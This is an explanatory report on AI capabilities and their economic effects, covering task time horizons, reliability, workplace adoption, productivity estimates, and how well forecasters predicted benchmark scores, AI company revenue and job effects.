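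### Time horizons outside software

That finding complicates the use of time horizons, which summarise a model's ability as the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts. The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. This works well for programming, but the Center for AI Safety decided that it didn't work for the Remote Labor Index. Current models can't transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours.

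METR extended its measurements beyond software and found that time horizons in other fields had also grown exponentially, but from very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If a model's horizon is ten hours in programming and six minutes in another field, and both double every four months, the second will take a little over two years to reach ten hours.

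These findings are compatible because time horizons can be a valid measure within each field but not across a mixture of fields. If a test combines long programming tasks, which models do well, with short music tasks, which they do poorly, the success rate will rise with task length.

A model with a short time horizon can still do a lot of paid work, because many long workdays consist of short tasks. An insurance clerk who handles 30 ten-minute claims works for five hours, but no single task takes more than ten minutes. METR similarly counts 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

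However, horizons measured with automatic scoring probably overstate how much finished work a model can deliver. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than scoring it with an algorithm. Similarly, maintainers rejected about half of the code that had passed its tests.

### Uneven and unreliable

AI models that can solve difficult problems often fail at easy ones, which is unusual in people. In GDPval, GPT-5 was good at calculations, yet more than half of the PDFs it made contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check its work carefully, including by viewing its files as images, the black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%.

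Agents also failed many of the freelance projects because they had trouble checking visual work. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often couldn't verify their work and fix mistakes, especially in architecture, game development and web development. For example, an agent that misreads a drawing can't easily tell that its own floor plan is wrong.

A high score on single tries can also hide unreliability. If a model has a 97% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, and the tries are independent, it will get the question right five times in a row only 86% of the time.

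Errors compound over the steps of a job. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To complete all ten correctly 95% of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. A model can therefore be almost perfect on single questions and still be too unreliable to run a process alone.

### When checking and retrying help

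Checking each step and retrying the failures can remove most of this problem. If a checker catches every mistake and the model gets one retry per step, the chance of failing a step twice is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The chance of completing all ten steps then rises from 60% to about 98%.

Retrying works only if the second try has a real chance of going better. On tasks near its time horizon, GPT-5 failed about a third every time and passed another third every time. If it passes the rest half the time, one try at each task would give a success rate of 50%, and even unlimited retries with a perfect checker couldn't raise it above 67%. A different model, a person or better instructions might help with the remaining third.

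The checker also has to recognise bad work. This is fairly easy when software can run a program or add up a column of figures, though even programming tests miss many faults. Judging a design is much harder. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its scores for earlier models were about right. The judge then passed 18.8% of the projects by Claude Opus 4.8, while people passed only 8.3%. Even if it had approved every good project, more than half of those it approved would have been unacceptable.

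In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and produce realistic pictures of it from a 3D model. The picture looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A checker would have had to open the 3D file to notice the problem. The judge was still useful for ranking models, and the critic agent improved the work, so an imperfect checker can help even if it isn't good enough to approve the final result.

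A person or reliable software also has to check some actions before an agent takes them, because mistakes can't always be undone. An agent can rewrite a paragraph as often as necessary, but it can't unsend an email to a customer, and it may not be able to recover a payment to the wrong account.

Checking takes time as well, which limits how much a model can save. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an arrangement in which an expert tries the model first and does the job personally if the result isn't good enough. Suppose the job takes seven hours by hand and checking the model's version takes one. If the model succeeds 47.6% of the time, the expected time is

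1 + (1 − 0.476) × 7 = 4.7 hours

That saves a third of the expert's time, ignoring the cost of the model. The expert breaks even if the model succeeds one time in seven, because checking takes one hour and the job takes seven. If checking took six hours, the model would have to succeed six times in seven for the expert to break even.

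## How widely is AI used at work, and does it show in productivity?

By early 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs, but the time they spent using it made up only about 5% of all US working hours. Many of them say it saves them time, but the savings they report are so small across the whole economy that ordinary swings in productivity growth could hide them. Economists haven't yet found a clear effect in national statistics.

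### Why the surveys disagree

Estimates of adoption range from under a tenth to more than two thirds, depending on whom researchers ask and what they count. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 21,000 workers in the United States and six European countries. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. The table compares these results with government surveys of firms.

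| Who answered | What counted as use | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workers | Generative AI for their job | Early 2026 | 43% | Bick and colleagues |
| Workers in six European countries | Generative AI for their job | Early 2026 | 32% | Bick and colleagues |
| US firms (Census Bureau) | AI in producing goods or services | Early 2025 | 7% | Bick and colleagues |
| US firms (Census Bureau) | AI in any business function | November 2025 | 17% | Bick and colleagues |
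| EU firms with at least 10 employees | Any of eight AI technologies | Early 2025 | 20% | Bick and colleagues |
| Executives in four countries | AI anywhere in the firm | Around the end of 2025 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |

The share of workers using AI is higher than the share of firms partly because a survey of firms can count a corner shop and a bank equally. If a town had nine shops, each with four employees who never use AI, and one insurance office where 32 of the 64 employees do, 10% of its firms and 32% of its workers would be using AI.

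The wording of the survey question matters more. Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". A bakery that used ChatGPT only to write its advertisements could truthfully answer no. In Europe, where the official survey asks about both kinds of use, five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as for production.

Even the Census Bureau's broader question probably misses some use. Bick and colleagues estimate that about 34% of American firms would have counted as users in the European survey, twice what the Census Bureau found. The European survey lists eight specific technologies, which may remind people of software they wouldn't otherwise think of as AI, while the American survey has a single general question about the past two weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of firms had adopted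 AI by the end of 2025, by the Census Bureau's measure.

The executives' figure of 69% probably overstates how common AI use is among firms. About 30% of the firms in the survey's American sample have at least 100 employees, compared with about 2% of firms nationally. Executives also answer questions about their own AI use before questions about the firm's, so some may report that their firm uses AI because they use a chatbot themselves.

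All these figures count a person or firm as a user however little they use AI. To measure intensity, Bick and colleagues asked workers how many days they had used generative AI in the previous week and for how long. Use came to 5.2% of all American working hours, about twice the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and over three times the share in Germany, France and Italy. The estimate is rough because workers chose from broad bands such as one to four hours a day. But the executives' own use, which averaged 1.5 hours a week, also suggests that use is light.

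### How fast it spread, and where

*AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that generative AI spread faster than personal computers or the internet did at comparable stages. Nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using it by late 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out. Counted from GPT-3's release in 2020, that took more than four years. Chatbots also had an advantage because they ran on phones and computers people already owned, while early computer users had to buy an expensive machine.

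In all seven countries that Bick and colleagues surveyed, more than half of workers in computing and mathematical jobs used AI, but fewer than 27% of those in personal services did. Information and communication was among the industries with the highest use, at over 48% in every country, while use in hotels and restaurants was below 33%. Use was 25 percentage points higher among workers with a university degree than among those without. In the United States, 53% of people in workplaces with more than 250 employees used AI, compared with 26% in those with fewer than ten.

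The best predictor of whether workers used AI was whether their employer encouraged it. Among workers whose employers provided neither AI tools nor training, 47% of those who were encouraged to use AI did so, compared with 10% of those who weren't. Differences in occupation, industry, firm size and demographics accounted for about half of the gap in AI use between the United States and Europe. Together with differences in encouragement, they accounted for nearly all of it in every country except Britain. The survey can't establish that encouragement causes people to use AI, because managers may be more likely to encourage it where staff already find it useful.

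### What happened in workplace studies

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that gradually introduced an AI assistant, which suggested replies during customer chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. *Who Uses AI (and How)?* (Imas, 2026) reports that the least experienced gained 30% to 35%, while the top fifth became hardly any faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. The assistant probably gave beginners the kind of answers that good agents already knew.

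Eleanor Dillon and colleagues (2025) tested a Microsoft assistant for email, meetings and documents with 7,137 office workers at 66 firms, randomly choosing who got access. About 80% of those with access used it. In the second half of the six-month experiment, these users spent two fewer hours a week on email and did less work outside normal hours. The researchers found no change in how many tasks people did or which ones, perhaps because workers can't reorganize a team's work on their own the way they can speed up their email.

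Other experiments found large gains on tasks that suited the model. Bick and colleagues describe one in which professionals wrote better and finished 40% faster with ChatGPT, and another in which law students saved 12% to 32% of their time on legal tasks with GPT-4. Boston Consulting Group consultants with access to GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, at much higher quality, when the tasks were within the model's abilities, but gave worse answers on work chosen to be beyond them.

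Results are less predictable when people have to decide what to use AI for. In Kenya, researchers gave some of 640 small-business owners a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. Average revenue didn't change, but the stronger businesses gained about 15% and the weaker ones lost about 8%. Both groups received similar advice. Imas attributes the difference to owners of weaker businesses choosing harder, more open-ended problems, on which the advice was less useful.

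Experiments like these can't be averaged into a figure for the whole economy, since researchers tend to pick work where AI looks promising. Bick and colleagues instead asked workers how many extra hours they would have needed in the previous week without AI. Americans who had used AI that week reported saving 6.1% of their hours. Only 37.1% of American workers had used it, so the saving across all workers was about 2.3%. The average for the six European countries was 1.4%.

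These are people's own estimates, which can be wrong. Developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. The survey did guard against exaggeration by counting any saving of less than an hour as zero.

### From a task to the whole economy

If the tasks that make up 10% of an economy's costs become 20% cheaper, its total costs fall by 2%. Daron Acemoglu used this kind of multiplication in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* to estimate how much AI would raise total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, write the formula as:

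gain over ten years = exposed share × worthwhile share × labour cost saved × labour's share

The exposed share is the part of the economy's tasks that AI could affect, and the worthwhile share is the part of those tasks where using AI would be profitable. The last term is needed because a firm that cuts its labour costs still has to pay for buildings and machines. Aghion and Bunel kept Acemoglu's value for that term but chose higher values for the other three.

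| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 19.9% | 60% | 2.1% |
| Worthwhile share | 23% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share | 57% | 57% | 0.7% |
| Gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | – |

Acemoglu's inputs give productivity growth of less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, and he puts the ten-year total at no more than 0.66% in his abstract. Aghion and Bunel's inputs give nearly 0.7 points a year. The last column recalculates Acemoglu's ten-year total of 0.7% with one of their values in place of his. Changing the exposed share has the largest effect and triples the result by itself.

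That input is also hard to estimate. The 19.9% comes from ratings of individual tasks, while the 60% comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require. AI can have many of the abilities a job requires and still be unable to take over many of its tasks, so 60% may be too high for this formula. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* estimates that 40% of labour income is exposed, which is between the two figures.

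Acemoglu's 23% now looks too low. It comes from a study of computer vision, the analysis of images, and reflects costs at the time. Aghion and Bunel reached 50% by assuming that computing costs would fall by 22% a year for a decade, and the same study implies about 80% if they halve every year. Prices for a given level of AI performance have recently fallen much faster than either. But a firm also has to connect a model to its systems and change how people work. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, point out that the costs of doing this are often high and hard to observe, and cheaper tokens don't reduce them much.

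In January 2026, Anthropic estimated a productivity gain of 1.8 percentage points a year from records of what people do with Claude, according to *AI Economics* (2026). It used about the same share of the wage bill as Acemoglu, but estimated that tasks went 9 to 12 times as fast, compared with 1.2 to 1.6 times in the experiments he relied on. It also made no reduction for tasks where using AI isn't worthwhile, reasoning that people who already use Claude for a task must find it worthwhile.

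Anthropic lowered its estimate to between 0.7 and 1.2 points after accounting for failed tasks and bottlenecks. That range may still be too high, because people tend to bring Claude the tasks it does well, and Anthropic has an interest in a high number. However, the trials behind Acemoglu's figure used models from 2022 and 2023, so they almost certainly understate what current models can save.

The formula leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research. Cheaper tasks raise productivity only until every firm has adopted the technology, but a faster flow of inventions could raise growth permanently. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, said in November 2026 that AI "could supercharge idea generation", as Rugaber (2026), in *Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, reports. Three days later the bank's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, said that gains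 in productivity would come only "in the future", according to CNA's *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*

### What the national figures show

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) agree with Jefferson about the record so far. In their November staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they concluded that AI's effect on total productivity growth appeared small. American productivity growth had picked up in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI. They finished most of their analysis in June, so it doesn't cover models released since.

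Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* (2026) estimates that productivity rose by about 1.9% in 2025, slightly below its long-run average. The economy grew by 2.2% that year while employers hired very few people, which looked like a sign that AI was raising output per worker, but the article gives several other explanations. For example, spending on data centres added to output, and tighter immigration policy removed workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low.

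AI could have had a real effect without making those figures look unusual. If workers turned the whole 2.3% time saving into extra output, productivity would be about 2.3% higher than without AI, or roughly 0.7 percentage points a year over the three years or so between ChatGPT's release and the survey. The true effect is probably smaller, because some people use the time to finish earlier, as the Microsoft experiment found. Realtid's *AI ökar tempot*, reporting on an analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, puts AI's contribution so far at 0.25 to 0.5 points. Productivity growth often changes by more than that from year to year for unrelated reasons.

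Comparing industries can reveal effects that national totals hide. Soto and colleagues grouped American industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and information, but the trend in every group has stayed fairly steady. If AI were already having a large effect, productivity growth in the most exposed group should be speeding up relative to the others.

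Bick and colleagues measured actual adoption instead of exposure and did find a link with productivity. Between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, an American industry with 10 percentage points more AI users gained an extra 2.9% in productivity, compared with its earlier trend. In Europe, a 10-point higher share of firms using AI was associated with an extra 2.2% to 5.2% between 2022 and 2024. The same European comparison showed no link for 2015 to 2019, before these tools existed, which makes it less likely that the industries now using AI had always grown faster.

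But the American result is too large to come from saved time alone. If 10 more workers in every 100 use AI and each saves about 6% of their hours, the industry saves 0.6% of its hours, about a fifth of the 2.9% gain. AI may also improve the quality of work, which this calculation leaves out. Or industries that were doing well for other reasons may have had more money and enthusiasm for AI. Bick and colleagues warn against treating the link as causal.

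### What has happened to jobs

The same industry comparisons show no clear link between AI use and employment in either the United States or Europe. More than 90% of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey said AI had not changed how many people they employed over the previous three years. Any effects so far seem to fall on particular groups. Carollo and colleagues see some evidence of an effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and Soto and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms are hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employ.

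Call centres are likely to lose jobs, because chatbots can answer many customers themselves and help the remaining agents work faster. If agents became 15% more productive, as in the customer-support study, and the number of problems stayed the same, companies would need 13% fewer agents. The loss would be smaller if companies used the savings to offer more support, and larger if chatbots dealt with many customers alone.

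### Why is the measured effect so small?

The simplest explanation is that people still use AI for very little of their work. Across the seven countries, workers reported that each hour with AI saved them 0.6 hours. If they use it for 5% of their hours, the total saving is only about 3%, before any problems reduce it. This would also explain why 89% of executives in the four-country survey reported no effect on sales per employee, since few managers would notice a change of 1% or 2% over three years. If light use is the main reason, productivity should rise roughly in step with the hours people spend using AI, but more hours will make little difference if AI doesn't help much even when people use it heavily.

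Another explanation is that firms need years to reorganise. Measured productivity can dip before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Suppose four of a company's 100 employees spend a year redesigning its work around AI. Output falls by 4% with the same number of staff, so measured productivity falls too, because the statistics don't include the value of the redesign. If the company later produces 10% more with the same 100 people, its productivity seems to jump.

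Electricity is the usual precedent for a delay between adopting a technology and becoming more productive. Early factories ran all their machines from one central shaft, and replacing the steam engine with an electric motor changed little. The large gains took about thirty years to arrive, once each machine had its own small motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Aghion and Bunel count thirty years from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s and conclude that AI's gains should arrive soon. Counting from ChatGPT would put them in the 2050s, so the precedent is a good reason to expect a delay but can't reliably predict how long it will last.

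Firms seem to be still learning how to use AI. Imas describes how use of an AI assistant within Microsoft surged after its introduction, then collapsed because employees had no protected time to learn it. The executives in the four-country survey expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. If slow reorganisation is holding back the gains, firms that redesigned their work early should pull ahead of rivals that use the same tools with their old procedures.

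The gains may also exist without appearing in the statistics. Statisticians often estimate a service firm's output from its revenue. If a translation agency uses AI to translate twice as many pages at half the price per page, its revenue doesn't change. Unless statisticians account for the price cut, they will record no growth. If this hides a large part of the gains, counts of pages, cases or customers should be rising faster than official output, mainly in services.

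Consistent with that, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found in *AI, Productivity, and Work* that American executives believed AI had raised productivity by more than the measured gains showed. The gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand rather than cost cutting. The executives could also be too optimistic. Official statistics already undercounted some improvements before generative AI, so mismeasurement would have to be growing to hide a new boom.

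Weak links, the stages of work that AI hasn't sped up, can hold back output even if every time saving is real. Fiona Chen and James Stratton (2026) studied AI coding tools at 500 firms and found that companies that sell software produced more after adopting them. According to Imas, output did not rise at companies that use software internally, such as a retailer with a website. A retailer whose programmers work faster may still have the same number of shops and customers. If weak links are the main obstacle, work should pile up just after the stages that AI has sped up, and output should rise only once firms expand the slow stages.

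The same could happen in scientific research. Aghion and Bunel point out that even if AI identifies several million potential new materials, scientists still have to test them in experiments. A laboratory with a long list of untested materials would get more from another technician or a faster instrument than from a model that suggests more materials.

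## Did forecasters see it coming?

Models improved faster than the typical forecaster expected on most of the tests people made predictions about, and AI companies' revenue also beat most forecasts. Some famous predictions about jobs had the timing far too early. But most people on forecasting panels didn't expect AI to have changed economic growth or employment much by now, and so far they have been right.

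### The first contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches machine learning at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict the best scores on four benchmarks for each of the next four years. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. They included MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. Steinhardt checked the first predictions in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). The forecasters had predicted best scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57% on MMLU by 30 June 2022. The actual best scores were 50.3% and 68%, both far above what they had thought likely.

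The MATH record came out on the day of the deadline. A day earlier, the 12.7% forecast might have looked slightly too optimistic. But the timing can't explain the whole miss. Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group that Steinhardt paid about $2,500, had given only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3% even by 2026. Models did improve more slowly than the forecasters predicted at recognising pictures altered to fool them.

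Some forecasters did much better the following year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published personal predictions for June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that progress was slightly slower than he predicted on MATH and slightly faster on MMLU. Forecasts on the public site Metaculus were about as accurate as his. The contest's paid forecasters again greatly underestimated progress on MMLU.

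The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, including experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events). The table shows the chances they gave to four results that later happened, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
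| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters didn't underestimate technology in general. They expected machines to remove 0.3 to 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

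### What AI researchers expected

Researchers' forecasts were reasonable for coding and music but decades too late for mathematics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Their combined forecasts gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment website from scratch and write a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new one. "Could" meant that a leading laboratory would be able to build AI that did the task within a year if it tried.

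AI probably reached both milestones on time or early. Agents were recreating entire programs by 2026, and listeners in 2025 could hardly tell Suno's songs from randomly chosen human ones. Neither result matches its milestone exactly, because a payment site also has to be secure and the human songs in that test weren't new hits.

The same researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median answer in a follow-up survey in December 2024 was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, 28 years earlier than that, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, a writer who had expected faster progress than most, had put the chance of AI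 solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. The AI critic Gary Marcus called a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, "pure fantasy", but Schmidt was one of the few who had predicted AI's progress in mathematics.

The surveys also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. By December 2024 it was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Nobody can check these forecasts yet, but each median was earlier than the last, so the older forecasts were probably too late.

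The exact years mean little, though, because they depended heavily on how the question was asked. In 2023, people asked when the chance would reach 50% answered 17 years on average, while answers from people asked for the chance at fixed years implied 34. Asking about all occupations instead of all tasks moved the date from 2047 to 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Even so, respondents expected much slower progress in mathematics than actually occurred.

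### A better year for forecasters

Forecasts for 2025 were much closer to the actual results. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The results below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Best score by the end of 2025 | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
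| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect in large part because of timing. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 scored 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 made before the announcement.

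Forecasters clearly expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified. Some reasoned that scores rise quickly once they pass the middle of the range, so this one would soon approach 90%. Epoch AI found the shortfall puzzling and doubted that faulty tasks explained it, since it put the error rate at 5% to 10%. But if all the faulty tasks that OpenAI's later audit found were impossible, the highest possible honest score was 84%, below the median forecast of 88%. That doesn't fully settle whether faulty tasks explain the shortfall, because 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one model, possibly with the help of memorised answers.

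The respondents weren't typical. Most had heard of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. That half was no more accurate about 2025 than the rest. The respondents overall overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

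### Forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and came third in the 2025 survey, predicted on 14 January 2026 that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month. By March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too low and expected more than 100 hours. METR can't check either forecast, because its tasks don't give reliable estimates above 16 hours.

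The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, it asked how long the best model's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

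On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, the panel's median expert predicted a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd did better than the median but still underestimated progress. In August 2025, Todd predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

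A few people expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in early 2025, describes AI taking over most AI research in 2027. In February 2026, the team behind it judged that progress had reached about two thirds of the pace they had expected and moved their date for human-level AI to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). By October, Todd put the pace at 70% to 90%, which still makes the scenario one of the more accurate forecasts. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, has since gone back to expecting AI to start rapidly improving itself in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

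### What extending a trend gets right

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple formula that continued the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecast, but it didn't clearly beat the formula. The formula did well partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly, such as energy technology.

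A forecast that extends a trend can depend more on which trend is chosen than on anything else. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4.9 hours in November 2025. The best model would reach about 20 hours by the end of 2026 if horizons kept doubling every 196 days, their average pace since 2019. It would reach 41 hours at the 131-day doubling time measured from 2023 onwards, and about 110 hours at the 89-day doubling time measured from 2024 onwards. Cotra's January forecast was close to the slowest of these projections, and the revised one was close to the fastest. Todd made a similar mistake in early 2025 by aiming halfway between the old trend and the faster one that had begun in 2024.

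People also extend trends on the wrong scale. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Adding two points every six months gives 10% after another 18 months, while doubling the score every six months gives 32%, then an impossible 128% a year later. A better rule for most benchmarks is to double the odds of a correct answer. Odds of 1 to 24 (4%) become 1 to 3 (25%) after three doublings, then reach 73% after six and 96% after nine. Even this rule fails if flaws in the test limit the highest possible score to 84%.

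No rule of this kind would have predicted the 2022 jump on the MATH benchmark. Forecasters had only a few results to extrapolate from, and a single model, Google's Minerva, then raised the record from about 7% to 50%.

### AI companies' revenue

Forecasters did worse on revenue than on benchmarks in 2025, even though revenue is a much more familiar measure. The table shows annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by 12. The 2025 result comes from Epoch AI and the 2026 results from Todd.

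| Forecaster | Companies | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median respondent, 2025 survey | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion by the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| *AI 2027* (early 2025) | The largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
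| Cotra (January 2026) | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion in December 2026 | $100 billion by July without xAI |

An outdated starting figure explains a small part of why the 2025 revenue forecasts were too low. The survey listed revenue as $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple. It grew 4.8-fold, so even tripling the correct figure would have produced a forecast that was far too low, at $19.2 billion.

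Todd may turn out to have been too optimistic, with a forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

Revenue can grow this fast without much visible effect on the economy. At $100 billion a year, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue is about 0.3% of American output, and some of it comes from customers abroad.

### Predictions about jobs and growth

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025, American training programmes offered a record number of radiology posts. The technology also developed more slowly than Hinton predicted, although people often cite this as a case where it arrived and radiologists kept their jobs. In 2021, image software could detect particular problems on particular scans, while radiologists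 also handled everything else, from unusual findings to advising other doctors. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Ten years later the country had about 20 million more jobs. This refutes the many headlines that treated the estimate as a forecast of unemployment, but not the estimate itself, which was about what machines could do.

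Early productivity estimates are harder to judge. In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth, but only over the ten years after wide adoption. Acemoglu's forecast of under 0.7% in total over ten years may be too low. If AI is already adding 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points a year, as the San Francisco Fed's analysis suggests, the gains would exceed that total in less than three years.

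Company leaders have tended to predict the direction of coding correctly but expect changes too soon. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September, this wasn't true of the software industry. The prediction was closer for Anthropic, where Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer. Anthropic later gave a figure of 80%.

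That January, Amodei also said AI was six to 12 months from doing most software engineering from start to finish. The deadline is now a month away, and people still decide what to build and review much of the result. Todd suggests adjusting such forecasts, because what leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. That forecast can't be scored until 2030. There are some signs of weaker hiring of young people, but nothing on that scale.

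### Is the common summary right?

Many people summarise this record by saying that forecasters underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how quickly it will change the economy. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania argues that people who predicted rapid improvement were clearly right, which makes the absence of a jump in growth or job losses more puzzling.

The first half of the summary is mostly accurate, except in cases such as SWE-bench Verified and Hinton's prediction about radiologists. The second half treats different people as one group. Most forecasters agreed that AI wouldn't have large effects on growth or employment by now, according to Todd, and the dramatic predictions came mainly from a few well-known individuals. Forecasting panels remain cautious. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a 2026 survey in which economists, AI experts,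 superforecasters and the public all expected moderate AI progress to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to productivity growth.

Forecasters also underestimated some economic changes besides revenue. Most panel members expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Cotra's 2025 forecasts were the reverse of the common summary, too high on nearly every benchmark and far too low on revenue. *AI 2027* also overestimated the speed of capability gains and underestimated revenue.

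Famous forecasts are a poor sample because people remember the ones that were confident and badly wrong, like Hinton's, or surprisingly right, like Schmidt's. They rarely quote cautious forecasts that turned out slightly low.

The timing of scoring creates another bias. If AI reaches a milestone in 2026 that someone forecast for 2054, the error is clear immediately. If AI had made no progress, the forecast would have stayed unscored for decades. Similarly, in an October review of forecasts for December, a prediction that the score has already passed is certain to be an underestimate, while one above the current score could still come true. This probably makes forecasters look somewhat more pessimistic than they were, though it can't explain misses on questions with fixed dates, such as MATH in 2022 or revenue in 2025.

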